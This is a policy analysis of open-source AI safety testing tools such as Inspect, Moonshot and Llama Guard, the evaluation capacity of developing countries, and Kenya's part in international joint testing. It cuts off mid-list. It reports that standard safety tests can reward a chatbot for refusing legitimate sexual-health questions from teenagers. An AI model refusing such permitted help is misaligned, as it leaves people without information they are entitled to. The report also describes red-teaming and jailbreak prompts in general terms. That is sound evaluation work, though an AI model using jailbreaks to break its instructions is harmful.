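# Open-source AI safety tools and governance capacity in developing countries

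## What the tools do and what a country needs to use them

Open-source AI safety tools are programs, test sets and models that help people find out how an AI system behaves and where it goes wrong. Governments, AI companies and universities publish them free of charge under public licences that let anyone use, inspect and change the code. People use them mainly for evaluation, which means testing what an AI model or system does, including whether it is safe.

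Developing countries have a practical interest in open-source AI safety tools. Most of these countries buy or borrow AI systems built by foreign companies and use them in clinics, schools, banks and government offices, often in languages the developers hardly tested. To find out whether such a system works and whom it may harm, a government needs people who can test it, and countries with few AI researchers have few such people. Free software might help make up for this shortage, depending on what it does and what it leaves users to do themselves.

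### Five kinds of tool

A testing framework sends prompts to a model, collects the responses, scores them and keeps a log, so an evaluation team does not have to write the code for these steps itself. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute publishes one such framework, Inspect.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. A typical item describes two people and asks which of them did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that the text does not say. A model that repeatedly picks the person from the stereotyped group scores as biased. A second version of the item adds the missing information to test whether the model follows the evidence or the stereotype.

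Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Petri, a red-teaming library from the American AI company Anthropic, automates part of this. One language model, the auditor, follows short written instructions and holds long conversations with the model under test. Another language model then scores the transcripts.

A safety filter, also called a guardrail model, labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It can check messages between users and a chatbot continuously, whereas the other tools are used for testing. Meta's Llama Guard is an open-weight safety filter, meaning users can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines.

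Bias-measurement toolkits mostly deal with decisions about people. AI Fairness 360, originally from IBM, takes a table listing each person's group and the decision they received, and computes measures of unequal treatment. For example, if a lending system approves 30% of rural applicants and 60% of urban ones, the toolkit computes a ratio of 0.5 between the two rates. An analyst still has to judge whether a lawful reason explains the difference.

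| Kind of tool | Example | What is open | What the user still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework | Inspect | Code | A programmer, access to a model, computing power, suitable test items |
| Benchmark | BBQ | Test items and scoring code | Model runs; translators and annotators for any new language or social group |
| Red-teaming library | Petri | Code and sample instructions | Access to the auditor, the judge and the model under test; people who read the transcripts |
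| Safety filter | Llama Guard | Weights, under Meta's own licence; the training data are closed | A machine that runs it around the clock, labelled local messages for checking it, staff who review its flags |
| Bias-measurement toolkit | AI Fairness 360 | Code | Decision records with group membership, the legal right to use them, a statistician |

Openness means something different in each row. With open code, a local engineer can add a language or a new scoring rule. With open weights, a ministry can filter messages without sending them abroad. With open data, a reviewer can see which harms a test includes or leaves out. Llama Guard has open weights but closed training data, so a Kenyan or Ethiopian user can run the filter but cannot check how much Swahili or Amharic its training examples contain.

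### What evaluation capacity consists of

Evaluation capacity is everything that a country needs in order to run evaluations, repeat them and act on them:

- skilled people, both programmers and statisticians and people who know the language, the law and the field of use;
- computing power, on site or rented;
- access to the model under test, through downloaded weights or a company's paid interface;
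- local data, meaning test items and labelled examples that reflect how people in the country speak and what harms them;
- tools;
- funding that lasts long enough to repeat a test when the model changes;
- a legal mandate, which gives someone the right to demand access and the power to act on a bad result.

A free tool supplies one of the seven items. Some releases provide a little more. A benchmark includes test data, though rarely local data. An open-weight model removes the need for a company's permission but moves the cost to hardware.

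*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in February 2026, sets out what a national system of this sort requires. The brief defines "assurance" as assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, and it draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It advises a country to decide which risks and qualities matter to it, choose methods, build skills and infrastructure, set rules or standards for judging the results, and cooperate with other countries. Software helps with the methods, but it doesn't provide the national risk assessment a country needs to decide what to test for. That assessment requires historians, lawyers and affected communities as well as engineers.

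An Indian adaptation of BBQ shows the labour involved. The original benchmark covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation, but not caste. Dias recounts that Indian evaluators first went through the question templates by hand, removing, changing and adding items. Annotators then checked that the templates made sense in India. The team machine-translated them into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the results, and worked out new scoring measures. The last stage, which free software speeds up most, was running the models and scoring their answers with an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's responses in place of a human.

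Running the tests also costs money, and the amount depends on how much is tested. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford University suite that measured 30 models across 42 scenarios. Using the closed models through their makers' paid interfaces cost $38,001, and running the open models took an estimated 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. But a health ministry testing one small open-weight model on 2,000 questions in its own language could probably manage with a single rented GPU for a few hours.

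The brief says medium to large models need four to eight GPUs and very large ones need dozens. These figures are loose because the brief ties them to MLPerf, a benchmark suite that measures hardware speed rather than safety. It also lists monthly prices on Google's cloud, from about $500 for the weakest GPUs to $64,000 for the strongest. A shortage of computing power therefore rules out repeated testing of the largest open-weight models long before it rules out a modest check.

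Money for staff is harder to find. Dias compares initial public allocations for trust and safety of roughly 2 million dollars in India and 7 million in Brazil with 2025 sums of between 36.5 and 82 million dollars for the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. Skilled people also emigrate for better pay, and certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff to cover AI.

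Even willing evaluators can face legal obstacles. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, used federated learning, which keeps data on local devices, and blockchain encryption to assess AI safety within Kenyan and regional data protection rules. Both are expensive and difficult to set up. Where technical testing isn't feasible, the brief suggests first assessing organisational practices, such as whether a supplier follows and documents a risk procedure. This reduces the need for GPUs but still requires trained assessors.

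### How large the shortage is

The figure that writers on this subject quote most often comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Tsado and Lee analysed usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network of AI practitioners that Lee founded. One per cent had GPUs on site. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of these could afford about 1,000 dollars a month, which by the post's estimate buys about two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. The remaining 95% worked on ordinary laptops or on Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. At two hours a day, HELM's 19,500 GPU hours would take more than 26 years.

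The 5% figure is a rough measure of who can evaluate a model. Zindi's members are not a representative sample of Africa's AI researchers, and the post argues for investment in GPU clusters. The post's prices work out to about $17 an hour, several times what a single A100 usually cost to rent at the time, so the paying group may have had more computing power than the post implies. Free Colab sessions are also enough for small tests on small models. Later publications have repeated the figure without updating it. The World Economic Forum (2025) applies it to "AI innovators" and adds an estimate of 7 million GPU hours of unmet demand over three years, but that estimate is for training models, which takes much more computing power than testing them.

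For *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*, Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) collected 118 self-reported institutional profiles from 28 African countries in March and April 2026 and kept 67 after a quality review. Average readiness for scientific computing was 40.1%, or 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. The weakest areas included GPUs, general computing power, software practice and connectivity. Many institutions, including some that had the hardware, had nobody with experience of managing a GPU cluster. The team recruited through mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, so institutions interested in computing were probably more likely to respond, and the true average may be lower.

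The lack of operating staff limits the use of free tools, because a testing framework requires someone who can get a model running and keep it running. In *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a study of AI investment across Africa, Hung (2026) similarly argues that infrastructure is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful governance capacity.

Counts of researchers are less complete than counts of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the firm Zeki on people who write AI papers, publish models or file inventions. Its 2025 figures are 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and about 11,100 in Brazil. That is about 65 per 100,000 people in the United States and between three and four in India. The data do not cover China or any African country. Publication share is a cruder indicator. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 0.83% of AI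 publications in computer science in 2024, but the count covers only English-language work, and 37% of the publications had no identifiable region.

None of these people are necessarily evaluators. *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026), a study for GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, covers evaluation skills separately. Experts rated seven groups of AI skills by how easy they are to find in Africa, and evaluation and quality assurance was the hardest to find, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. It made up 14% of some 9,900 AI job postings but only 0.63% of about 27,300 African code repositories on GitHub, or roughly 170 repositories.

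The gap is probably real but smaller than these shares suggest. The study sorted repositories by keyword and put 64% of them in the language group, which may well include test sets for African languages. Some of the expert ratings are also weakly supported. Every importance and availability score for Central Africa is a whole number, as one would expect from a single respondent or a very small group.

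Legal mandates are scarce too. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 and found a national AI policy or an equivalent framework in 73 of them. They found signs that governments had put their frameworks into practice in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% of cases in the Global South, the index's term for developing economies. A case is one policy area, such as children's rights or public procurement, in one country, so a single document can account for several cases.

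Even the 45% figure somewhat overstates progress, because a training course counted as implementation. Courses and workshops were the most common activity, found in 70 countries, while only 28 countries had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. However, the index relies on public evidence, so a government that acts without publishing anything scores too low. In the Global South, 78% of the cases rested on non-binding texts. In many of these countries, an evaluator who found a serious fault in a public system would have no official body to report it to, and the supplier would have no duty to fix it.

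### The case for substitution

Even with shortages this large, the case for relying on free tools is stronger than the list of seven items suggests. Skilled engineers need months to write a testing framework, but every country can then copy it in minutes at no extra cost. The software already contains some of what specialists know, such as which attacks to try, how to score an answer and what to record. Petri does some of the work of inventing test conversations, and an automated judge does the grading, which used to take people long hours of reading. A country can also run an open-weight model within its borders without any company's consent.

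A country may also not need to advance the science of evaluation. Robert Opp of UNDP, in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, observes that most governments deal with AI mainly as adopters. An adopter has to find out whether a particular product works for its own citizens.

An essay from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, makes a related argument about "open-access AI" in Africa. It uses the term for every form of model sharing, from downloadable weights to access through a company's interface, so it is more about models than testing software. The essay argues that sharing lets outside evaluators scrutinise a model and retrain it for safety, and gives more people a say in what counts as acceptable behaviour. It also argues that sharing cuts costs, and reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, costs about 3% as much to run as comparable closed models. The number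 of open-source developers in Rwanda and Nigeria grew by more than 45% between 2022 and 2023, so there are people who could use shared models.

The essay nevertheless concludes that open access cannot by itself ensure that African countries take a meaningful part in governing AI safety. Developers alone decide what they share, and they can become less open, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral did. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, said that his requests for access to models met with scepticism. About half the population of Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries in the region average 87 blackouts a year. AI funding goes mainly to applications in health, farming and education, with little for safety. The essay advises researchers to specialise in tests that others neglect, especially multilingual ones, and to offer that expertise in return for access.

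These doubts apply to testing tools to different degrees. The concern about electricity and GPUs applies in full. Dependence on the giver is less of a concern because nobody can take back a copy that a ministry has stored, although the copy becomes outdated as models and attacks change. One of the essay's examples, a January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights, is out of date because the US government withdrew the rule that May. The rule had also exempted openly published weights.

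Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using one word, substitution, for three different claims.

The boldest version of the claim is that tools replace researchers, so a country can evaluate AI without any of its own. Establishing this would require a case in which officials without research training ran a test, noticed where it went wrong, and acted on what it found. Dias rejects this version outright, saying that automation cannot replace human assessors, though open-source tools can save them a good deal of work.

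A more modest claim is that tools let a few researchers do more, and the work of Tattle, an Indian civil society organisation, offers some support for this. Tattle started from safety frameworks by the industry consortium MLCommons and brought together native Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, to write prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. They wrote more than 1,000 prompts and found places where the frameworks did not fit India. The existing categories and templates meant the group did not have to start from scratch, though Dias does not record how much time this saved. Tools of this kind also don't help a ministry that has no researchers to use them.

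Finally, the tools might help train researchers. GSMA reports that practitioners rate project work, apprenticeships and participation in open-source communities among the best ways to acquire applied AI skills, though this is their opinion and not a comparison of trainees who learned in different ways. Tsado and Lee point out, however, that researchers on donated cloud credits never learn to install and manage a cluster. Testing software that runs at the press of a button could have the same drawback. If the tools do help train researchers, that matters more in the long run than their other benefits, because people who have learned on other people's tests can go on to design their own.

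### What the error rates mean

How much a few people can do with a tool depends on how much of its output they have to check. A safety filter makes two kinds of error. It can pass unsafe content (missed harm) or flag safe content as unsafe (over-flagging).

Suppose a public health chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The filter catches 700 of these and misses 300, or 30%. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 99,000 safe messages, which adds 9,900 false alarms. Staff then have 10,600 flagged messages to review, of which about 7% are harmful. At half a minute each, this takes 88 hours. Most of the flags are false alarms because safe messages outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a 10% error rate on safe messages produces far more flags than the harmful messages do.

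Researchers often report a filter's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of harmful items that the filter finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision is 0.066 and recall is 0.70, which gives an F1 of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. On a benchmark in which half the items are harmful, the same filter still has a recall of 0.70, but its precision rises to 0.875 and its F1 to 0.78. A published F1 score is therefore a poor guide to daily use unless the test set contains about the same share of harmful material as the real traffic. To check this, a country needs a labelled sample of its own messages. Error rates also vary by language and are likely to be higher in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets for training or testing AI.

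Automated judges make the same two errors, but these are easier to overlook. If a model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000, a judge with the error rates of the filter above catches 140 of them and wrongly marks 80 of the 800 safe ones, for a total of 220. The reported rate of 22% is close to the true 20%, yet more than a third of the marked answers are harmless and 60 harmful ones are missed. A developer who used the marked answers to repair the model would be correcting many harmless answers. Comparing totals would not reveal these errors, so someone who reads the language has to check a sample of individual answers, which is why Dias holds that human oversight of automated scoring remains essential. The free judge saves most of the reading, but the rest still requires people who can read the language and check the answers, and they were already scarce.

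Anyone who says that a free tool has stood in for research capacity in a particular country should be able to answer four questions:

1. What came free: code, weights, data, or the time of experts elsewhere?
2. What people and resources did the users still have to find?
3. What evidence is there that anyone used the tool, beyond a download count or an announcement?
4. How reliable were the results, and who checked them in the language and setting concerned?

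## Inspect and Moonshot: testing software released by governments

In May 2024, two governments gave away software for testing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The United Kingdom released Inspect on 10 May, and Singapore launched Moonshot on 31 May. Inspect is for people who write code, while Moonshot also has a web interface for people who do not.

### Inspect and its library of tests

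The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, built Inspect and uses it for many of its own tests. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the intended users included start-ups, academics, AI developers and "international governments". The government wanted people around the world to test AI in a consistent way. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, hoped that other safety institutes and universities would build on the code. The stated aims did not include helping countries with few AI researchers.

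The institute published Inspect under the MIT licence, which allows even commercial use if the copyright notice is kept. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024), the engineer who leads Inspect's development, argued that open code attracts contributors and builds trust because outside researchers can check the methods. He said the institute works on cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and the autonomy of AI systems. A ministry buying a chatbot for its clinics has other concerns, such as whether the chatbot will recommend wrong doses.

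Inspect needs questions to put to a model, so in November 2024 the institute worked with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute to add Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described "dozens" of tests in coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, general knowledge and other fields. The library held more than 70 by July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025). By June 2026 it held more than 200, and the number of contributors to Inspect's own code had grown from just over 50 to more than 240, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

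A small team has kept this library running, at times with difficulty. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, says the maintainers asked the institute for the equivalent of three full-time staff but dropped from 1.5 to 1.2. They needed $50,000 to keep going until November, and individual grant-makers provided it. The London non-profit Generality Labs has since taken over the library and accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a fault or list their own test in a public register, whose quality checks Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes as "fairly minimal". A Kenyan engineer who finds a mistake in a test can therefore correct her own copy at once, but other users get the correction only if the maintainers act on her report.

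When Arcadia Impact asked users for feedback on the tests in September 2025, six people at the UK institute and two at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sent detailed replies. The problems included tests that crashed, tests that gave wrong results without warning, and tests that changed when other software they relied on was updated. Some users ran their own checks before trusting a test. The maintainers were seeking funding, which gave them a reason to stress the problems, but they were also describing faults in their own product. A ministry with one engineer will need to check ready-made tests too, since even staff at two of the best-funded institutes in the world have to do so.

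### How an Inspect test runs

A test in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Inspect runs the test and keeps a log.

1. The dataset is a table. One column holds the questions, and another holds the right answers or instructions for marking.
2. The solver is the procedure that puts each question to the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. Others make the model reason step by step, criticise its first answer, hold a conversation or use tools.
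3. The scorer compares the reply with the right answer. Matching the text is enough for a multiple-choice question. For a free reply, the scorer is usually an automated judge.
4. The log records every question, reply and score, and the user can read it in a web browser.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation includes an example that tests whether a model understands what other people know. Each item is a short story in which people enter and leave rooms and move things about. One ends with the question of where Hannah will look for a sweater, and the right answer is "pantry". The model is prompted to reason, answer and then criticise its own answer. Because the result may run to several sentences, a second model marks it. The test takes fewer than 20 lines of code and runs with a single command. To test another company's model, the user changes the model's name in that command.

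The choice of solver affects what the score means. A model allowed to criticise and improve its answer often scores higher than the same model replying straight away. A ministry that wants to know what patients will see should use the plain solver or, preferably, send its questions through the chatbot itself.

Apart from access to a model, Inspect users need only modest hardware. Most tests in the library need half a gigabyte of free memory, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and the library and its data need about 35 gigabytes of disk space. A question-and-answer test therefore runs on the ordinary laptops most African data scientists use, provided the model runs elsewhere. Tests that let a model run code inside a sealed-off environment can need another 65 gigabytes of disk space and up to 32 gigabytes of memory. Where the connection is poor, an engineer can download the test data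 once and carry it to a machine with no internet access, although that machine then needs its own model.

Larger tests require much more than Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's playbook lists a safe place to run untrusted code, a system for managing and recording requests to AI companies' models, and enough computing power to host models. According to the institute, every team attempting serious evaluation has had to build much of this from scratch. The playbook explains how the institute built its own and links to the code where it is public. It is mostly about advanced models and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, so a ministry testing a model on a list of health questions can ignore most of it.

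Inspect also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten new versions in September 2026 and still describes the software as beta. Evaluators who want to repeat a test a year later should record which version they used the first time.

### Moonshot and the starter kit

Singapore had been working on testing software for longer. Two of its public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, announced a toolkit called AI Verify in May 2022 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot*, 2022). AI Verify tests older kinds of AI for fairness, robustness and similar qualities. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, pointed out that it cannot test language models, a gap that Moonshot filled.

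IMDA developed Moonshot with the AI Verify Foundation, a group of companies and other organisations interested in AI testing. The AI company DataRobot and the investment firm Temasek helped tailor it to industry's needs, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*. Moonshot was aimed mainly at businesses, but its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as Inspect's, so a ministry may use it on the same terms as a business.

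A Moonshot test, called a recipe, consists of a dataset and a metric, much like the dataset and scorer in Inspect. A group of recipes is called a cookbook. Moonshot also has red-teaming tools, some of which generate hostile prompts automatically, and its users can send the same prompt to several applications at once.

Moonshot differs from Inspect mainly in how people use it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how to run a test in a web browser. The user picks the application, pastes in an access key, ticks a test such as "Data Disclosure", enters a second key for the automated judge, chooses the number of prompts and clicks "Run". In this example the judge is GPT-4o, a paid model from OpenAI. The user can then download a report with a grade from A to E, along with every prompt and response. A health official with no programming experience could do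 all of this.

Somebody has to install Moonshot first, though. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, this means typing commands and setting up Python, Git and, for the web interface, Node.js. A chatbot on the ministry's own server also needs a connector, a small piece of code that links it to Moonshot. A technician could probably set up both in a few days, and other staff could then run tests without help.

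The letter grades are easy to read but can mislead. One recipe measures how often a model completes a toxic phrase with more toxic language, and it gives an A for any score from 0 to 19 on a scale of 100, so a model that scores 18 gets the same grade as one that scores 0. The foundation tells users to judge for themselves what is acceptable, which is the part that someone without testing experience will find hardest.

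IMDA has written guidance on this. It published a draft for comment in May 2025 and the finished version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the following January. The guidance is voluntary. It deals with applications built on language models, such as a chatbot with its own instructions and documents, and covers five risks:

- false or invented statements;
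- bias in decisions;
- undesirable content, such as hate speech;
- leaks of sensitive data;
- prompts that trick the application into ignoring its safety rules.

The reader first decides which of these risks matter and what score to require, then runs the tests and compares the results with that score. IMDA explains how to write good questions, how many to use and when to distrust an automated judge. For a ministry without experienced evaluators, this advice may be more useful than the software, because it covers the work the software leaves to the user.

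The ready-made tests that IMDA recommends are less helpful outside the region. For harmful content, its list has one test for Western countries, one for Singapore and one for Southeast Asia, and the last two were still in development in January 2026. The list has no test for any African country. IMDA advises readers whose situation the list does not cover to write their own tests.

### Testing a Kiswahili health chatbot

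Suppose a health ministry in East Africa wants to know whether a chatbot gives correct medical advice in Kiswahili, and decides to ask it 200 questions. That is a sensible number, since IMDA suggests at least 100 to 200 for a broad topic. Inspect or Moonshot does the running, scoring and logging. The ministry has to supply:

- questions in the Kiswahili that patients write, including spelling mistakes and English words;
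- a reference answer to each question that agrees with national treatment guidelines;
- paid access to the chatbot and to the model that acts as judge;
- a check on the scorer by people who know both Kiswahili and medicine;
- a decision about what score is good enough.

The ministry has to know what it is worried about before anyone can write the questions. At a February 2026 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026), Mala Kumar of the red-teaming organisation Humane Intelligence described a primary healthcare organisation in Nigeria that wanted a benchmark. Its staff could not say whether they feared invented statements in Yoruba, bias in Hausa or something else. Kumar recommends that experts first try to make the system fail and then write a benchmark for the failures they find.

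Ready-made safety tests can even reward the wrong behaviour. Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle told the same panel about an organisation for people with HIV that wanted teenagers to be able to talk to its chatbot about sexual health. Developers train most models to avoid that subject. A standard test could easily reward the chatbot for refusing to answer, even though this organisation would consider a refusal a failure.

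The questions and reference answers are also the main expense. If a clinician takes 15 minutes to write each question and its answer, a set of 200 takes 50 hours, and a colleague who spends five minutes checking each pair adds about 17 hours. The software makes 400 calls, 200 to the chatbot and 200 to the judge, which would probably cost a few dollars at usual prices.

Access can be harder to get than funding. The supplier has to allow the test and provide a technical connection, so the ministry should put both requirements in the contract. Even then, the ministry sees only the chatbot's replies. IMDA recommends also testing the internal components, because a chatbot can retrieve the wrong document and still give the right answer by luck. The supplier would have to give the ministry access to these components.

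The judge needs checking because it may read Kiswahili badly. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports a joint test in which human reviewers disagreed with the automated results in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The ministry could have two clinicians mark 50 replies without seeing the judge's marks. If they disagree with the judge on ten, about a fifth of its marks are unreliable, and the clinicians should mark all 200 replies themselves.

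Now suppose the chatbot answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly, or 80%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. If the ministry requires 75%, the chatbot has probably passed, but not by enough to be sure. The ministry would need four times as many questions to halve the margin. The margin is wider for any single topic. If 50 of the questions are about pregnancy and the chatbot gets 80% of those right, the margin for that topic is 11 points.

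The formula assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample of what patients ask and that every mark is correct. A judge that marks too generously raises the score without widening the margin. Asking each question ten times is useful for checking whether the chatbot's answers vary between runs, but the sample size is still 200 because the repeats add nothing about questions that are not on the list.

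An average also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. The 40 wrong answers could all be slightly incomplete, or three of them could recommend a dangerous dose. The ministry should count dangerous answers separately, but 200 answers is a small sample for that. Even if none of the 200 is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 dangerous answers in every 100,000.

Detecting a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, though IMDA says that roughly 10,000 are enough. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure even once is only 63%. No ministry can write 92,000 prompts by hand, so to find rare dangers, ministries have to rely on red-teaming and on monitoring the chatbot once it is in use.

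Testing software cannot determine whether 80% is enough. IMDA says no single pass mark suits every application, since a tool for diagnosis has to be more accurate than one for general enquiries. The answer also depends on what help people would otherwise have. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time might help people who have nobody else to ask but endanger those who would otherwise have seen a nurse.

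### Who uses the tools

Evidence that people use a tool can mean four different things:

1. Availability: the tool is online and the licence allows its use.
2. Download: someone, or some machine, has fetched a copy.
3. Trial: a named organisation has run tests with it.
4. Official use: a public body has relied on the results in a decision.

Both tools are available, but Inspect's download figures are much higher than Moonshot's. Inspect had been downloaded 115.5 million times by late summer 2026 or soon after, including 3.7 million times in the latest 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*. DepScope's *aiverify-moonshot* lists 19 downloads a week for Moonshot in February 2026.

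Both figures count downloads, not users. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes such figures as highly inaccurate, because scripts and copies of the package index can inflate them, while saved copies on users' machines lower them. Many software teams also use a system that reinstalls every package whenever someone changes the code. A team that does this 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month. If 30 trainees copy the software from one memory stick, their copies don't add to the count.

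Inspect's download figures also vary too much to reflect the number of users. DepScope's *inspect-ai* shows 3.3 million downloads in one week around mid-July 2026, almost as many as pepy.tech later counted in 30 days. The number of people testing AI models is unlikely to have fallen by three quarters in between. Good First Issue, a website that lists open-source projects, gives a better indication of scale. In June 2026 it showed that about 2,170 people had bookmarked Inspect on the code-sharing site GitHub, which also held 550 separate copies of the code. Moonshot's 19 downloads a week exclude everyone who installs it directly from the source code, but they hardly suggest a large following.

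Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of downloads or contributors by country for either tool. Such a breakdown would be only a rough guide, because download counts reflect the location of the computer, which may differ from the user's. For example, an engineer in Kampala who rents a server in Virginia would count as an American user.

Specialist evaluators already use Inspect. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests advanced models, tried it for three months and then gave up its own framework. Apollo told the UK AI Security Institute that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, an American evaluator, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. The institute chose to publish these testimonials, but Apollo's willingness to replace a framework it had built is good evidence that Inspect saves work. Apollo and METR already had engineers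 who could have written the software themselves, so their experience is weak evidence of how much Inspect would help people without research capacity.

Governments use Inspect too. The UK institute runs it routinely, and CAISI based its version of Cybench, a cyberattack test, on the one in the library, according to a UK staff member quoted by Arcadia Impact. The international network of safety institutes, which includes Kenya, used Inspect in joint testing. The UK institute also mentions "other government institutions" without naming them. This is official testing, but it falls slightly short of the fourth level because neither the UK institute nor CAISI has the power to approve or ban a model.

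The evidence for Moonshot is thinner, and other Singaporean projects are easily confused with it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot in which the foundation matched 17 organisations that used AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms could use their own tools, and the one that tested the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport used software it had written itself.

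Late in 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence also organised a red-teaming exercise with institutes from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Experts in culture and language listed stereotypes found in their own countries, then tried to get language models to produce them by prompting in their own languages. IMDA does not mention Moonshot in its account of the exercise, which depended on the experts' knowledge of which stereotypes to look for.

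Training programmes also provide little evidence of uptake. In 2025 the research programme AI Singapore and UNDP agreed to extend their work on AI skills to Southeast Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands. *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing of real world applications* (Bhaskar, 2025) does not link the agreement to Moonshot. The foundation also accredits testers, but the scheme is for firms that sell testing services.

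No public account has surfaced of a ministry or regulator in a low- or middle-income country using either tool by itself. The OECD's online catalogue lets users describe their experience with a tool, but its *Inspect* entry contains no examples from any country. Some use may well have gone unreported, because neither licence requires users to register, ministries seldom publish their internal tests, and an official who tried Moonshot briefly would have no reason to announce it. A regulator that had refused or withdrawn an AI system because of such a test would be more likely to leave a public record.

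At two meetings in Geneva in 2026, two years after Inspect and Moonshot were released, government representatives repeatedly said they had no dependable way to evaluate the AI systems they were dealing with, according to IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026). Some may never have heard of the tools, and publicity would help them. Others may know the tools but lack the clinicians, test questions or access to suppliers' systems that the Kiswahili example requires.

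## Kenya in the international joint testing exercises

Kenya is the only African country whose government is known to have worked on tests that used Moonshot and Inspect. Staff of its AI safety institute translated prompts into Swahili, marked models' responses and later wrote their own test tasks. Kenya took part through an international network, in which richer members, mainly Singapore and the United Kingdom, ran the models. Its experience is therefore good evidence of what a small team can add to a shared test, but much weaker evidence that it could run one alone.

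### The network and its pilot

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to develop shared methods for testing advanced AI. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Kenya was the only African member and was represented by Philip Thigo, its Special Envoy for Technology. In December 2025 the UK Government announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The ten members stayed the same.

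The network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search had found no later test by October 2026.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Adan and colleagues point out that the pilot's report lists only the three lead institutes, so nobody outside the network can tell whether a Swahili speaker from Kenya checked the Swahili results.

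### Testing chat responses in ten languages

In February 2025 the network tested whether models are as safe in other languages as they are in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full. The test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity, and there is no record of Kenya taking part in it.

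The full set contained 699 prompts:

- 251 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its instructions;
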